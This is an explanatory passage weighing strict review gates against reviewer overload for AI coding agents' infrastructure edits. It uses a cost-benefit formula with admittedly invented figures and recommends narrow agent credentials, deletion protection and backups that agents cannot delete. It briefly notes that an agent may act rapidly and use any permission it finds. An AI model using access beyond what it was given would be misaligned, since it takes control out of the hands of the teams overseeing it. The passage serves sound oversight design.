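Strict gates slow people down. In Soualhi and Suleiman's AIDev data, agents' pull requests that mixed application and infrastructure changes took about three times as long to merge as comparable ones with only application code. Reviewers who receive too many requests may also start approving them out of habit. When GitHub began holding suspicious runs, TechRepublic advised maintainers not to approve unclear cases just to clear the queue.

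An agent's edit may not deserve more suspicion than a person's. Barrak and colleagues found similar rates of smells in agents' and people's edits, and recommend applying the same infrastructure checks whoever the author is. This policy also covers agents whose involvement isn't disclosed. It still makes sense to give agents narrower credentials than people, because an agent can act many times in a minute and may use any permission it finds.

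The case for strict gates comes from rare losses that nobody can undo. Let *p* be the chance that an edit is seriously harmful, *d* the chance that a reviewer notices, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. On average, a review is worthwhile when

> *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one edit in 10,000 would cost the team $1 million, reviewers catch half of these, and each review costs $50. Reviewing every edit then prevents an average of $50 in losses per edit, which only covers the cost of the review. If nearly all the danger is in a tenth of the edits and the team can identify them, reviewing only those prevents about $500 in losses per review. But if reviewers are so overloaded that they catch only one harmful edit in ten, reviewing every edit prevents an average of $10 in losses for each $50 review.

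The figures are invented, and nobody has measured *p* or *d* for infrastructure changes. The formula also understates the danger to a small company, which might not survive losing its only database, however low the average cost. For such losses, a second barrier is better than relying on one reviewer. Deletion protection and a backup that the deploy identity can't delete would still work if the reviewer approved the wrong plan.
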